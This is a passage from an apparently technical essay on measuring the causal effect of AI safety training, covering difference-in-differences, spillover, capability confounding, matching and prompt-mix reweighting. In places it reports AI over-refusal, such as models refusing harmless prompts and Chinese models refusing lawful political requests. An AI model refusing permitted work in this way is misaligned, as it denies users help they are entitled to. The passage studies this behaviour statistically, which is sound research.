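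The same four rates make the training look helpful on the first scale and harmful on the other two. This happens because assuming parallel trends on a different scale gives a different predicted targeted rate for the model without safety training.

| Scale | What parallel trends assumes about both groups | Predicted rate without training | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | They gain the same number of points | 60.0% | +10.0 points |
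| Log-odds | Their odds of a safe answer multiply by the same factor (here 3.35) | 77.0% | −7.0 points |
| Share of remaining room | They lose the same share of their unsafe answers (here two thirds) | 83.3% | −13.3 points |

The untrained model would have had only one rate on those prompts, so at most one of these predictions can be right. They would agree only if both groups had started at the same rate or the untargeted rate had not moved.

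Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved a general version of this. Parallel trends holds on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order essentially only in three situations: the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, untreated outcomes have the same distribution before and after, or the population is a mixture in which one part is as good as randomly assigned and the outcomes of the rest are stable over time. The theorem concerns rescaling each unit's own outcome, so it applies when the unit is a category of prompts or a model, each with its own safe-response rate. It raises no concern for single answers graded safe or unsafe, because relabelling 0 and 1 as 0 and 100 changes nothing of substance.

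Data can sometimes show that parallel trends can't hold on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna looked at US states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015. Parallel trends on every scale would have implied a negative number of workers earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour in those states, which is impossible. When they started in 2010 instead, they found no contradiction. A developer with many categories of prompt could run the same check. Suppose the share of untargeted categories scoring below 50 percent fell from 30 to 10 percent, while only 10 percent of targeted categories started below 50 percent. Subtracting the same 20 points would leave −10 percent of targeted categories below 50 percent.

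When the scale does matter, a researcher should justify the choice by what changed the results on the untargeted prompts. A more lenient judge that passes an extra 5 percentage points of all answers, safe or unsafe, adds the same number of points to both groups. A new output filter that catches two thirds of unsafe answers on any topic cuts the unsafe rate by the same proportion in both groups. A general shift towards caution might multiply the odds of a safe answer by a similar factor in both groups. A new release can include all three changes, in which case no single scale is right.

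It is easier to choose comparison prompts that start near the same rate. In the earlier worked example, the rate for cyberattack requests rose from 70 to 88 percent and the rate for fraud requests rose from 72 to 80. Without the training, the predicted rates for cyberattack requests on the three scales are 78.0, 78.4 and 78.6 percent, so the estimated effect is between 9.4 and 10 points whichever scale the researcher uses.

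Rescaling also can't reverse the direction of that effect, because the two groups change places. If the targeted prompts start below the untargeted ones and finish above them, they have gained relative to them on any scale that preserves order. The same is true of the comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, where Fable scored lower without a system prompt and higher on claude.ai. In the example at the start, the targeted prompts began and ended behind, so the direction of the effect could depend on the scale. Comparison prompts near 100 percent are especially misleading, because they have so little room to gain that subtracting their change in points removes almost none of the general improvement.

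### When the comparison prompts get trained too

If safety training on cyberattacks spills over to fraud requests, the comparison prompts have received some of the treatment. Write $\tau_T$ for the training's effect on the targeted prompts and $\tau_U$ for its effect on the untargeted ones. If trends would otherwise have been parallel, difference-in-differences estimates

$$d=\tau_T-\tau_U.$$

Spillover makes the estimate too small if it is in the same direction as the main effect, and too large if it is in the opposite direction. As an example of the latter, a model that learns to associate danger with computer code might become less likely to refuse a fraud request written in ordinary prose.

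In the worked example, the rate on fraud requests rose by 8 points. If none of this rise was spillover, the training's effect on cyberattack requests was 10 points. If all of it was, the effect was 18 points, the whole before-and-after change. The true effect lies between these figures as long as the training did not make answers about fraud less safe and those answers would not have become less safe without it. This range is wide, but a developer can report it without extra data.

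It is uncertain how much safety training in one category usually spills over into others. The closest evidence comes from the opposite treatment, harmful fine-tuning, which Domingues and colleagues studied. It also worsened behaviour on subjects outside the training data.

Choosing comparison prompts involves a trade-off. Requests about fraud resemble requests about cyberattacks, so a new judge or a more capable model probably affects both in the same way, but the safety training is also most likely to spill over to fraud requests. Requests for medical advice may be free of spillover but follow a different trend. A researcher can use several comparison groups, some closer to the target than others. If fraud requests gain 8 points while medical and self-harm requests gain 5 each, spillover may account for the extra 3. Different underlying trends could produce the same pattern, though, and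 telling the two explanations apart requires a sibling model without the safety training.

### Hundreds of answers, eight models

Using other companies' models as the comparison group avoids spillover between prompts but leaves very few independent cases. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, which asked whether Chinese models are especially reluctant to answer political requests or just more cautious in general. The study measured two differences, one between Chinese and US developers and the other between political and other harmful requests. It had no before-and-after comparison and did not examine safety training.

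The researchers gave 58 requests of each kind, matched for severity, to four Chinese and four US models, which produced 924 usable responses. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. If all 924 responses were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be at most about 13 points, and the result would look convincing.

But responses from one model are not independent, because they all reflect the same training. Suppose that among models from one country, the difference between political and other refusals varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Comparing four models with four others then gives a standard error of

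$$20\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}\approx 14\text{ points},$$

however many prompts each model answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore used a randomisation test to measure how often a difference this large would appear if the country labels were arbitrary. They repeated the calculation for all 70 ways of splitting the eight models into two groups of four. Of these splits, 17 (24.3 percent) gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so the result is weak evidence of a national pattern.

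The estimate also depended heavily on which models were in the panel.

| Models compared | Estimate | Randomisation p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four US and four Chinese | +18.4 points | 0.243 |
| Without GPT-4o | +16.8 | 0.429 |
| Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.9 | 0.800 |
| Adding Qwen2.5-7B as a Chinese model | +13.1 | 0.389 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most permissive US models. Leaving them out removed the whole effect, so the apparent difference between countries may have come from those two models alone.

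The researchers relied more on experiments within each model. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, in sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in foreign democracies and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. This compares each model with itself. A generally cautious model would refuse more in all three settings, so caution alone could not produce the gap of about 62 points between requests set in China and those set in foreign democracies.

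This experiment identifies the effect of a place name on an answer, but not which part of a model's training made the place name matter. Liu and colleagues discuss spillover from safety training on related harms as one possible reason why the Chinese models also refused much harmless political criticism. Other possible reasons are developers' caution about regulation and the content of the training data, and the study could not separate the three.

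For safety training, the number of independent units depends on how the developer assigned the treatment. If one company adopted a technique and another did not, there are two units. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, make the same point about comparing California with New York to estimate the effect of a divorce law. Even if parallel trends holds on average, something peculiar to either state in those years is likely to distort the comparison.

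The worked example has this weakness too. Its margin of error was about ±5 points with 1,000 cyberattack prompts and 1,000 fraud prompts, but those prompts come from only two categories. The margin doesn't account for the possibility that an unrelated update improved answers about fraud. With two treated and two untreated categories, there are six ways to choose which two are treated, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in six. With 20 categories, ten of them chosen at random for training, that chance falls to one in 184,756.

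### What earlier checkpoints can show

Parallel trends can sometimes be rejected before anyone looks at the scores. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Dukes and Shahn, 2025) identifies when knowledge of causes and effects is enough to do this. One such case is when earlier outcomes influenced who received the treatment. The only other assumption needed is that causally connected variables are correlated, which means that effects don't cancel out exactly. Developers who train on prompts that the last model failed are using earlier outcomes to decide what gets treated.

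If earlier checkpoints exist, a researcher can also run a pre-trend test, which checks whether the two groups were drifting apart before the treatment. A cyberattack score that had been gaining on the fraud score for three checkpoints would probably have continued to gain without new training. Economists often have plenty of data for this test. Abadie and colleagues use state divorce rates starting in 1958, eleven years before the first reform in their sample, and the average rates in reforming and other states moved closely together over those eleven years. By contrast, someone comparing model releases may have only two or three earlier data points.

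With so little data, passing the test is only weak evidence that there is no drift. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth studied 12 papers from leading economics journals and calculated, for each, how large a steady drift the usual test would miss half the time. In the worst case, a drift of that size would have produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a nominal 95 percent interval would have contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time. In a simple case with one comparison before the treatment and an equally precise one after, a drift that the test misses half the time will also produce a falsely significant effect half the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

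The same weakness would affect tests on model checkpoints. With 200 prompts in each group, the margin of error on each difference-in-differences estimate is about ±11 points. If the groups were drifting apart by 8 points per checkpoint, a single earlier comparison would detect the drift only about one time in four. The drift would add 8 points to the estimated effect.

Relying only on results that pass the test can increase the bias. Researchers measure the gaps before and after the treatment relative to the same baseline, usually the last checkpoint before training. Suppose the cyberattack prompts are catching up, but happen to score too low at the baseline. The earlier drift then looks smaller than it was, so the data pass the test, and the later gain looks larger than it was. Roth found that in most of the 12 papers, the bias was larger among simulated datasets that passed than among all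 of them. In some cases, it was more than twice as large for the first period after treatment. These calculations assume a steady drift, and published papers may be an unusual sample.

Even a powerful test covers only past trends. Developers often introduce new safety data in the same release as new coding data and a new reward model, so results on two groups of prompts that had moved together for years could diverge at that release for reasons unrelated to the safety data.

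Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail question with one about size. They allow parallel trends to fail after the treatment, but limit the failure in proportion to what happened before. In one version, the violation after the treatment can be at most $M$ times the largest violation between successive periods before it. If that earlier violation was $v$ and the estimate for the first checkpoint after training is $d$, the effect lies between

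$$d-Mv\quad\text{and}\quad d+Mv.$$

Suppose the largest change in the gap between the cyberattack and fraud scores from one checkpoint to the next before training was 4 points. With an estimate of 10 points, the effect lies between 6 and 14 if the later violation of parallel trends was no larger than the earlier ones ($M=1$), and between 2 and 18 if it was up to twice as large ($M=2$). The range first includes zero at $M=2.5$. A reader can then judge whether a violation 2.5 times the largest earlier one is plausible, given what else changed in that release.

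Adding the sampling error of ±5 points from 1,000 prompts per group lowers the breaking point to about 1.25, even before allowing for error in the 4-point figure. The software package *HonestDiD* does the full calculation. Such bounds might leave a clear answer for an effect as large as the 32.5-point rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they would require a comparison group and scores from earlier releases on the same test. OpenAI's headline comparison provides neither.

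### LaLonde's test

All these checks use the same data as the estimate. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, checked observational methods against the results of a randomised experiment. In the 1970s, a US programme called National Supported Work gave jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to people with poor prospects, including women on welfare and men who had been in prison or addicted to drugs. A lottery decided which applicants got a place, so comparing the later earnings of those who did and didn't get one gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. For the participants in LaLonde's data, the programme raised annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

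LaLonde then replaced the applicants who had lost the lottery with people from national surveys, the kind of comparison group an economist without an experiment would have had to use. Difference-in-differences with eight such groups of women gave effects from $2,126 to $3,578, all at least twice the experimental figure. With six groups of men, the estimates ranged from −$1,637 to $1,714. Four of those six fell between $226 and $484, but their standard errors were $539 to $884, so one could hardly use them to tell a useful programme from a useless one.

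The lottery also shows why difference-in-differences went wrong. Among women who lost it, earnings grew by $2,942 between 1975 and 1979 without the programme, compared with $233 to $1,684 in the eight survey groups. The women who applied had often just seen their earnings fall. Among those who won a place, average earnings had dropped from $854 two years before the programme to $393 in the last year before it. Some recovery was likely in any case, and difference-in-differences counted it as an effect of the programme. Similarly, when prompts are chosen for safety training because a model has just failed them, its results on those prompts can improve even without the training.

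Checking the groups' earlier earnings did not reliably expose the bad estimates. One survey group of 118 women on welfare closely matched the trainees in background and in 1975 earnings ($937 against $895), yet the estimates based on it were about $2,100 too high. Another estimate, which adjusted later earnings for age, schooling and race, came within $19 of the experimental result, but a careful economist would not have trusted it because the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 in earnings before the programme began.

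Later researchers had more success with LaLonde's data. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that observational methods can sometimes reproduce an experiment's results and researchers are now better at judging when. An important lesson is to discard comparison units that resemble none of the treated ones. The comparison men in one of the surveys had earned about $14,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. The equivalent in a safety test would be to drop untargeted prompts that the model always answers safely if it fails on the targeted ones half the time.

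Another improvement is to let the underlying trend differ between kinds of unit. Mendez's *Covariates in Difference-in-Differences* uses a later version of the data on men, in which the experimental effect is $1,794. Plain difference-in-differences gave an estimate of $3,621. Adding workers' age, schooling and earlier earnings as ordinary controls didn't change the estimate, because fixed characteristics cancel out in the subtraction. Allowing workers with different characteristics to follow different trends lowered it to $1,711. For prompts, the characteristics might include the starting safe-response rate, language and length.

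That result is less reassuring than it looks, because its standard error of $704 would make it compatible with anything from about $330 to $3,090. An analyst without the experiment also could not have known which version to believe. Imbens and Xu found that modern methods largely agree with one another on these data once the groups are comparable. But when they ran placebo tests, estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings from before it started, they generally found one, so the methods may agree because they share the same bias.

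### The same test with model checkpoints

Researchers could use open models to repeat LaLonde's exercise for safety training. They would train two branches from one checkpoint of a model such as OLMo-2, the first with safety data on certain categories of request and the second with replacement data. The difference between the branches on the targeted prompts is the experimental estimate of the effect. The researchers would then set aside the second branch and estimate the effect from the first alone, using each comparison group an outsider might choose.

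Suppose the runs gave these safe-response rates:

| Prompts | Before | After, without safety data | After, with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| Untargeted | 70% | 78% | 83% |

The true effect on targeted prompts is $80-64=16$ points. Difference-in-differences within the trained branch gives $(80-50)-(83-70)=17$, which looks like a success. The hidden branch shows that two errors almost cancelled:

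$$\underbrace{17-16}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{(64-50)-(78-70)}_{\text{failure of parallel trends: }6}-\underbrace{(83-78)}_{\text{spillover: }5}.$$

The two errors might not cancel in other categories, so the researchers should report both. They should also record which estimates passed a pre-trend test and whether the sensitivity bounds contained the true effect. These records, collected over many categories and several models, would show how far an outsider can trust those checks.

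The researchers would need to choose the targeted categories as developers do, for example by picking those that the last checkpoint handled worst. Choosing at random would make the test too easy, because parallel trends would then hold on average. Close agreement in a one-billion-parameter model would be only weak evidence about a leading model, where safety training may generalise more widely and so spill over more.

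No published study appears to have run this test on safety training. The controlled experiments by Tice, Sam, Lu and Plaut and their colleagues produced the kind of matched models it needs, but they were designed to measure effects, not to check an outsider's estimate against them. The closest evidence comes from Opoku and Banahene's small experiment with leaked test questions, in which separately trained versions revealed an effect that a comparison within one model missed.

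## Should capability be held constant?

Greater capability can raise a new model's safety score without extra safety training. Whether researchers should correct for this by comparing models of equal capability depends on where the extra capability came from.

A capability gain that came from more pretraining or new coding data is a confounder. It arrived in the same release as the safety training and raised the safety score on its own, so adjusting for it removes a distortion. But safety training can also change capability. For example, training on thousands of disguised requests for malware may teach a model to recognise malware, which can lead it to refuse more of those requests. Better recognition is then part of how the training works, and a researcher who holds it constant removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from finished models,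 so they can't separate capability gained through safety training from capability gained in other ways.

Safety training can also lower capability. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, tested for this with school mathematics problems. Updating all of a model's weights changed capability most, but a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights still noticeably reduced it in every model. If a weaker model misses more disguised requests, adjusting for capability overstates what the training achieved.

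### Total and direct effects

Let $C(1)$ be the model's capability with safety training and $C(0)$ its capability without it. Let $Y(a,c)$ be the outcome on a prompt with training status $a$ and capability $c$. The total effect of the training then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1,C(1))-Y(0,C(0))]}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1,C(0))-Y(0,C(0))]}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1,C(1))-Y(1,C(0))]}_{\text{effect through capability}}.$$

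Suppose a model would answer 70 percent of harmful requests safely without safety training and 82 percent with it. If the training did not improve the model's recognition of harmful requests, it would answer 77 percent safely. The total effect is 12 percentage points, of which 7 are the direct effect and 5 come through better recognition.

Suppose also that the previous model scored 62 percent, and that other updates added 8 points to the new model's score by making it more capable. There are then three different figures for the same release.

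| What the researcher adjusts for | Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 points | How much safer is the new model than the old one? |
| Capability gained from other training | 12 points | What did the safety training achieve? |
| All the capability gained | 7 points | What would it have achieved without improving recognition? |

A developer deciding whether to repeat the training needs to know its total effect, however the training produced it. The direct effect matters more to someone who expects the next model to recognise these requests even without this training.

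Even then, 7 points may be the wrong forecast. Better recognition alone might do little for a model that has not learned to refuse, raising the rate only from 70 to 72 percent. For a model that already has the better recognition, safety training would then raise the rate from 72 to 82 percent, a direct effect of 10 points. A researcher who reports a direct effect therefore has to say at what level they held capability.

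In a controlled training experiment, the total effect needs no adjustment for capability, because if two branches differ only in safety training, any difference in their capability is an effect of that training. The direct effect is harder to estimate, because nobody can readily build the model that scores 77 percent. The researcher has to infer its score, which usually means assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both capability and safety.

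*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) estimated both kinds of effect for a different treatment, the way a team of AI agents is organised. The agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. The researchers first estimated how much each alternative raised the score compared with a baseline team of one manager and eight coders, then adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

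| Alternative to the baseline team | Total effect | Effect after adjustment | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | +24.1 points | +3.9 points | 84% |
| A team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +6.4 | 76% |
| A team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +14.4 | 6% |

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting agents to test and fix the program, and the written specification in some other way. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the set-ups at random, so the total effects are causal. They caution that the shares in the last column are not causal, because they observed the agents' behaviour rather than assigning it.

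In the same regression, among runs with the same testing and fixing, those in which an agent discovered harm scored 17.6 points lower. This is probably because worse programs gave agents more harm to discover, not because discovering harm made the programs worse. The share of the single agent's advantage explained by the three behaviours also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender, it was only 16 percent and not clearly distinguishable from zero.

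### Matching on capability

Matching is a common way to hold capability constant. For each treated unit, the researcher finds untreated units of similar capability and uses their average outcome to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. No published study appears to have done this to measure the effect of safety training.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses matching to study groups of models that vote on an answer. Voting helps little if the models all make the same mistake. Tieman and Markou asked whether models that construct their answers differently share fewer mistakes. They measured the difference by compressing pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, since two answers with similar structure compress better together. They then selected the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible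 groups of five from 38 models. The "treatment" is selection for diversity, and the outcome is the number of right and wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

The diverse groups might simply have contained better models, so Tieman and Markou matched them with other groups in four steps.

1. **Choose the variables.** They used the average accuracy of a group's members and the average gap in accuracy between members. When they tried matching on average accuracy alone, some of the effect of uneven accuracy looked like an effect of diversity. They matched on one half of each benchmark's questions and counted right and wrong answers on the other half, so lucky guesses could not influence both.
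2. **Find neighbours.** A group counted as a match if it was within half a standard deviation of the selected group on both variables. If fewer than 50 groups qualified, the researchers widened the window in steps, up to two standard deviations.
3. **Check balance.** Small differences remained. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the selected groups were still 0.06 to 0.15 standard deviations more accurate than their matches.
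4. **Correct the remaining gap.** They used a regression to estimate how the outcome changes with capability, then shifted each match's outcome to the capability of the selected group.

The last step adapts a method by the economists Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens. For a treated unit with outcome $y$ and capability $z$, and $n$ matches with outcomes $y_c$ and capabilities $z_c$, the estimated effect is

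$$y-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\big[\,y_c+\hat\beta\,(z-z_c)\,\big],$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the change in the outcome per point of capability. Suppose a safety-trained model has a capability score of 62 and answers 80 percent of harmful requests safely. Its two matches have capability scores of 60 and 58 and safe-response rates of 74 and 72 percent. Without a correction, the effect is $80-73=7$ points. If each point of capability adds half a point of safety, the matches' corrected rates are 75 and 74 percent, and the effect is 5.5 points.

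In the ensemble study, the correction cut the diverse groups' advantage in correct answers under majority vote from 1.95 to 0.84 per 100 questions, so the small imbalance left after matching had produced more than half of the original advantage. The reduction in wrong answers fell less, from 1.58 to 1.26 per 100, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 2.17. The diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the matched groups 12.7. Tieman and Markou note that matched groups can still differ in ways nobody measured.

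Matching whole models on capability would be harder. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the bias left by matching is worst when there are several variables to match on and few untreated units to choose from. Tieman and Markou had half a million groups to choose from, whereas a study of safety training might have a few dozen models. A new leading model may also be more capable than all its possible matches, in which case the estimate depends heavily on the correction.

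The correction in turn depends on the regression. *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects* (2025) describes a similar correction, which improves the estimate if the regression has the right form and otherwise makes little difference. In a separate analysis of pairs of models, Tieman and Markou found that the correlation between diversity and shared mistakes depended on how they adjusted for capability. It was −0.27 with no adjustment, −0.15 when they adjusted using ranks, and −0.08 when they fitted a straight line to the raw scores. The interval for the last figure included zero.

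### Equal scores do not imply equal responses to training

Even two models with identical test scores may react differently to the same training. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, proved a simple theorem about this. Anyone who predicts the effect of training from capability scores alone must make the same prediction for both models. If the models' true responses are $r$ and $r'$, the larger of the two prediction errors is at least

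$$\tfrac12\,|r-r'|.$$

Capability scores can perfectly predict the effect of safety training only if the training affects all models with the same scores equally. Suppose two models have the same scores, but the same training would raise one's safe-response rate by 20 points and the other's by 4. A prediction based only on the scores must be the same for both models. A prediction of 12 points is off by 8 for each, and any other prediction is off by more for at least one.

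The theorem doesn't establish how much such models differ in practice. To find out, Liu, Zhou and Wang gave checkpoints from five families of open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training runs of only eight update steps in mathematics, code, science or reading. This was skill training, not safety training. For the Granite family, predictions from capability alone had a typical error of 1.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for predictions based on how each checkpoint had responded to four other brief training runs.

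Part of that gap may come from a poor prediction rule rather than from missing information. In the three families used to develop the method, predicting from capability gave an error of 9.99, and predicting from the brief training runs gave 7.77. Ignoring the individual checkpoint and predicting the average response of the other families gave 7.90.

In a matched comparison, the other updates in a release may affect the untreated model differently from the treated model, even if the two have the same scores. The untreated model's change would then be a poor estimate of how the treated model would have changed without safety training. Researchers with access to the weights could first give both models the same short training run and check that they change in similar ways.

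### Matching on a noisy score

Matching can also go wrong because test scores are partly due to chance. Suppose the categories of request that a developer targeted averaged 60 percent safe before the training, the untargeted categories averaged 70 percent, and both would have gained equally without it. Ordinary difference-in-differences would then estimate the training's effect correctly. A cautious researcher might still pair each targeted category with an untargeted one that also scored 60 percent.

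An untargeted category that scores 60 percent when its group averages 70 percent probably scored low partly by chance. If 80 percent of the variation in scores within the group is lasting and the rest is chance, the category's expected score on a second test is 62 percent. The matched comparison group therefore rises by an extra 2 points through regression to the mean, and the estimated effect is 2 points too small.

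Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, worked out when matching is still worthwhile. Call the lasting share of the variation the reliability, $r$. Let $g_0$ be the gap between the two groups before the treatment, and $g_1$ the gap there would have been afterwards without it. In the simplest version of their model, where one hidden trait drives the scores, matching on the earlier score gives the smaller bias when

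$$(1-r)\,|g_1|<|g_1-g_0|.$$

If the 10-point gap would have narrowed to 7 without any training, ordinary difference-in-differences is wrong by 3 points. With a reliability of 0.8, matching is wrong by $0.2\times7=1.4$ points. Matching is worse than difference-in-differences if reliability is below about 0.57.

Ham and Miratrix applied their analysis to a study of how a change of principal affects mathematics scores in Missouri schools. Schools that lost their principal were often already declining, and matching on earlier scores and pupil demographics probably reduced the bias. They also found that matching on several earlier scores raises reliability, so a researcher with several checkpoints should match on more than the last one.

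Matching on capability scores also risks regression to the mean. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) extends the warning about this problem to any characteristic that changes over time. Matching on a fixed characteristic, such as the language of a prompt, avoids it.

### Adjusting for capability measured after the training

Adjusting for a model's final capability can create a false effect even when capability doesn't affect safety. Suppose better training data makes models more capable and safer, while safety training lowers capability by 5 points and raises the safe-response rate by 8 points.

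| Model | Final capability | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, no safety training | 60 | 60% |
| Better data, no safety training | 65 | 70% |
| Ordinary data, safety training | 55 | 68% |
| Better data, safety training | 60 | 78% |

On average, the models with safety training score 73 percent and those without it score 65 percent, which gives the correct effect of 8 points. But a researcher who compares only models with a final capability of 60 finds scores of 78 and 60 percent, an apparent effect of 18 points. This estimate suffers from collider bias. Safety training lowers capability, so the safety-trained models needed better data to reach 60, and the 18 points include the benefit of that data.

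### Three alternatives

The most direct remedy is to measure capability before the treatment, at the last checkpoint without safety training. Safety training can't have altered that score, so adjusting for it leaves the total effect intact. *Who Pays More for Safety?* applies the same logic with its unaligned baseline. The earlier score does not account for other training that happens during or after safety training. There is also no clear "before" when safety work begins with the pretraining data, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

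Developers can also report the changes in safety and capability side by side, as Domingues and colleagues did for harmful fine-tuning. This requires no assumption about how one affects the other. If safe answers rise by 12 points while capability stays level, general improvement is an unlikely explanation. But a mathematics or coding score might not reflect better recognition of harmful requests. To check, a developer could ask each version of the model to label requests as harmful or harmless without answering them.

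A comparison at equal task performance is more useful for choosing between training methods. Suppose method A gives safe answers to 92 percent of harmful requests and helpful answers to 80 percent of harmless ones, while method B gives 88 and 90 percent, so neither is plainly better. If a weaker version of method A gives 83 percent safe and 95 percent helpful answers, a straight line between A's two results predicts 86 percent safe answers at B's level of helpfulness, which makes method B 2 percentage points safer at that level.

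A group of models can avoid wrong answers by answering fewer questions, so Tieman and Markou similarly compared diverse and matched groups when they answered the same number of questions. Under majority vote, the diverse groups still gave about one fewer wrong answer per 100 on the seven benchmarks where this comparison was possible. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups' advantage shrank from 0.77 wrong answers to 0.11 in this comparison, because most of it had come from answering less often.

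Outsiders who have access only to finished models cannot use the first remedy, but they can report the estimate both with and without an adjustment for final capability. In the example of the 20-point gain, the adjusted estimate is 7 and the unadjusted estimate is 20, and the total effect of 12 lies between them. The range is sure to contain the total effect only if greater capability raises the safety score, safety training did not lower capability, and no hidden factor, such as better data, distorts the adjusted estimate.

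## Does one average effect describe all kinds of prompts?

Safety training can work well on one kind of prompt and hardly at all on another. Statisticians call the average treatment effect among prompts of one kind, $k$, the conditional effect:

$$\tau_k=\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{kind } k\,].$$

A headline figure averages these conditional effects, weighting each by that kind's share of the test set, $w_k$:

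$$\tau=\sum_k w_k\,\tau_k.$$

Suppose safety training raises the safe-response rate by 20 points on plain harmful requests and by 2 points on disguised ones. If 90 percent of the test prompts are plain, the average effect is $0.9\times20+0.1\times2=18.2$ points. If only 30 percent are plain, the average effect of the same training is 7.4 points.

The mix of prompts can also change which of two methods looks better. A rival method that adds 12 points on plain requests and 10 on disguised ones would average 11.8 points on the first test set, 6.4 points worse than the other method, and 10.6 on the second, 3.2 points better.

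### How much the mix matters in practice

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gave 21 released open models prompts from four English benchmarks and used judge models to sort over 7 million answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They did not change the models' weights or instructions, so the audit shows how behaviour varies with the prompts, but not the effect of safety training. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that it answers unsafely.

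| Model | Over-refusal: OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest | Harmful compliance: OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 29.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Jais-7B | 3.1% | 31.4% | 4.9% | 14.9% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 17.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

ToxiGen, a collection of hate speech and harmless statements about 13 social groups, supplies 125,672 of the 126,527 harmful prompts in these three benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance is about 0.4 percent if every harmful prompt counts equally, but 14 percent if every benchmark does.

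Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) across the 21 models in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, although with so few models the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. The two studies measured different outcomes, because Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe even when the model doesn't refuse.

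### Reweighting to the prompts users send

A researcher can remove the arbitrary influence of the test mix by choosing the weights deliberately. If a share $q_k$ of the relevant requests in real use is of kind $k$, the average effect in use is

$$\tau_{\text{use}}=\sum_k q_k\,\tau_k.$$

Al Hasan and Biswas apply the same idea to comparisons between social groups. If a larger share of a benchmark's prompts about one group are toxic, a model will refuse prompts about that group more often even if it treats both groups alike. They therefore calculate each group's refusal rate as if its prompts had the benchmark's overall share of toxic ones. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of toxic and 10 percent of harmless prompts about a group, and 70 percent of that group's prompts are toxic. The raw refusal rate is 59 percent, but with an overall toxic share of 50 percent the adjusted rate is 45 percent.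 On ToxiGen, which is nearly balanced, the adjustment for Llama-3-8B was at most 1.16 percentage points.

Reweighting costs precision when the test set has few prompts of a kind that is common in use. If answers vary about equally for each kind, reweighting a set of 1,000 prompts from a 90/10 mix to a 30/70 mix multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.9}+\frac{0.7^2}{0.1}=5,$$

so the result is only as precise as one from 200 prompts in the right proportions. Like the exposure estimates by Yu and colleagues, reweighting also assumes that the test prompts of each kind resemble the real ones.

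Sampling real conversations avoids having to sort them into kinds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of de-identified ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had the model that succeeded it write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them, were correct 54 percent of the time. That comparison covers at most 27 cases, from nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases.

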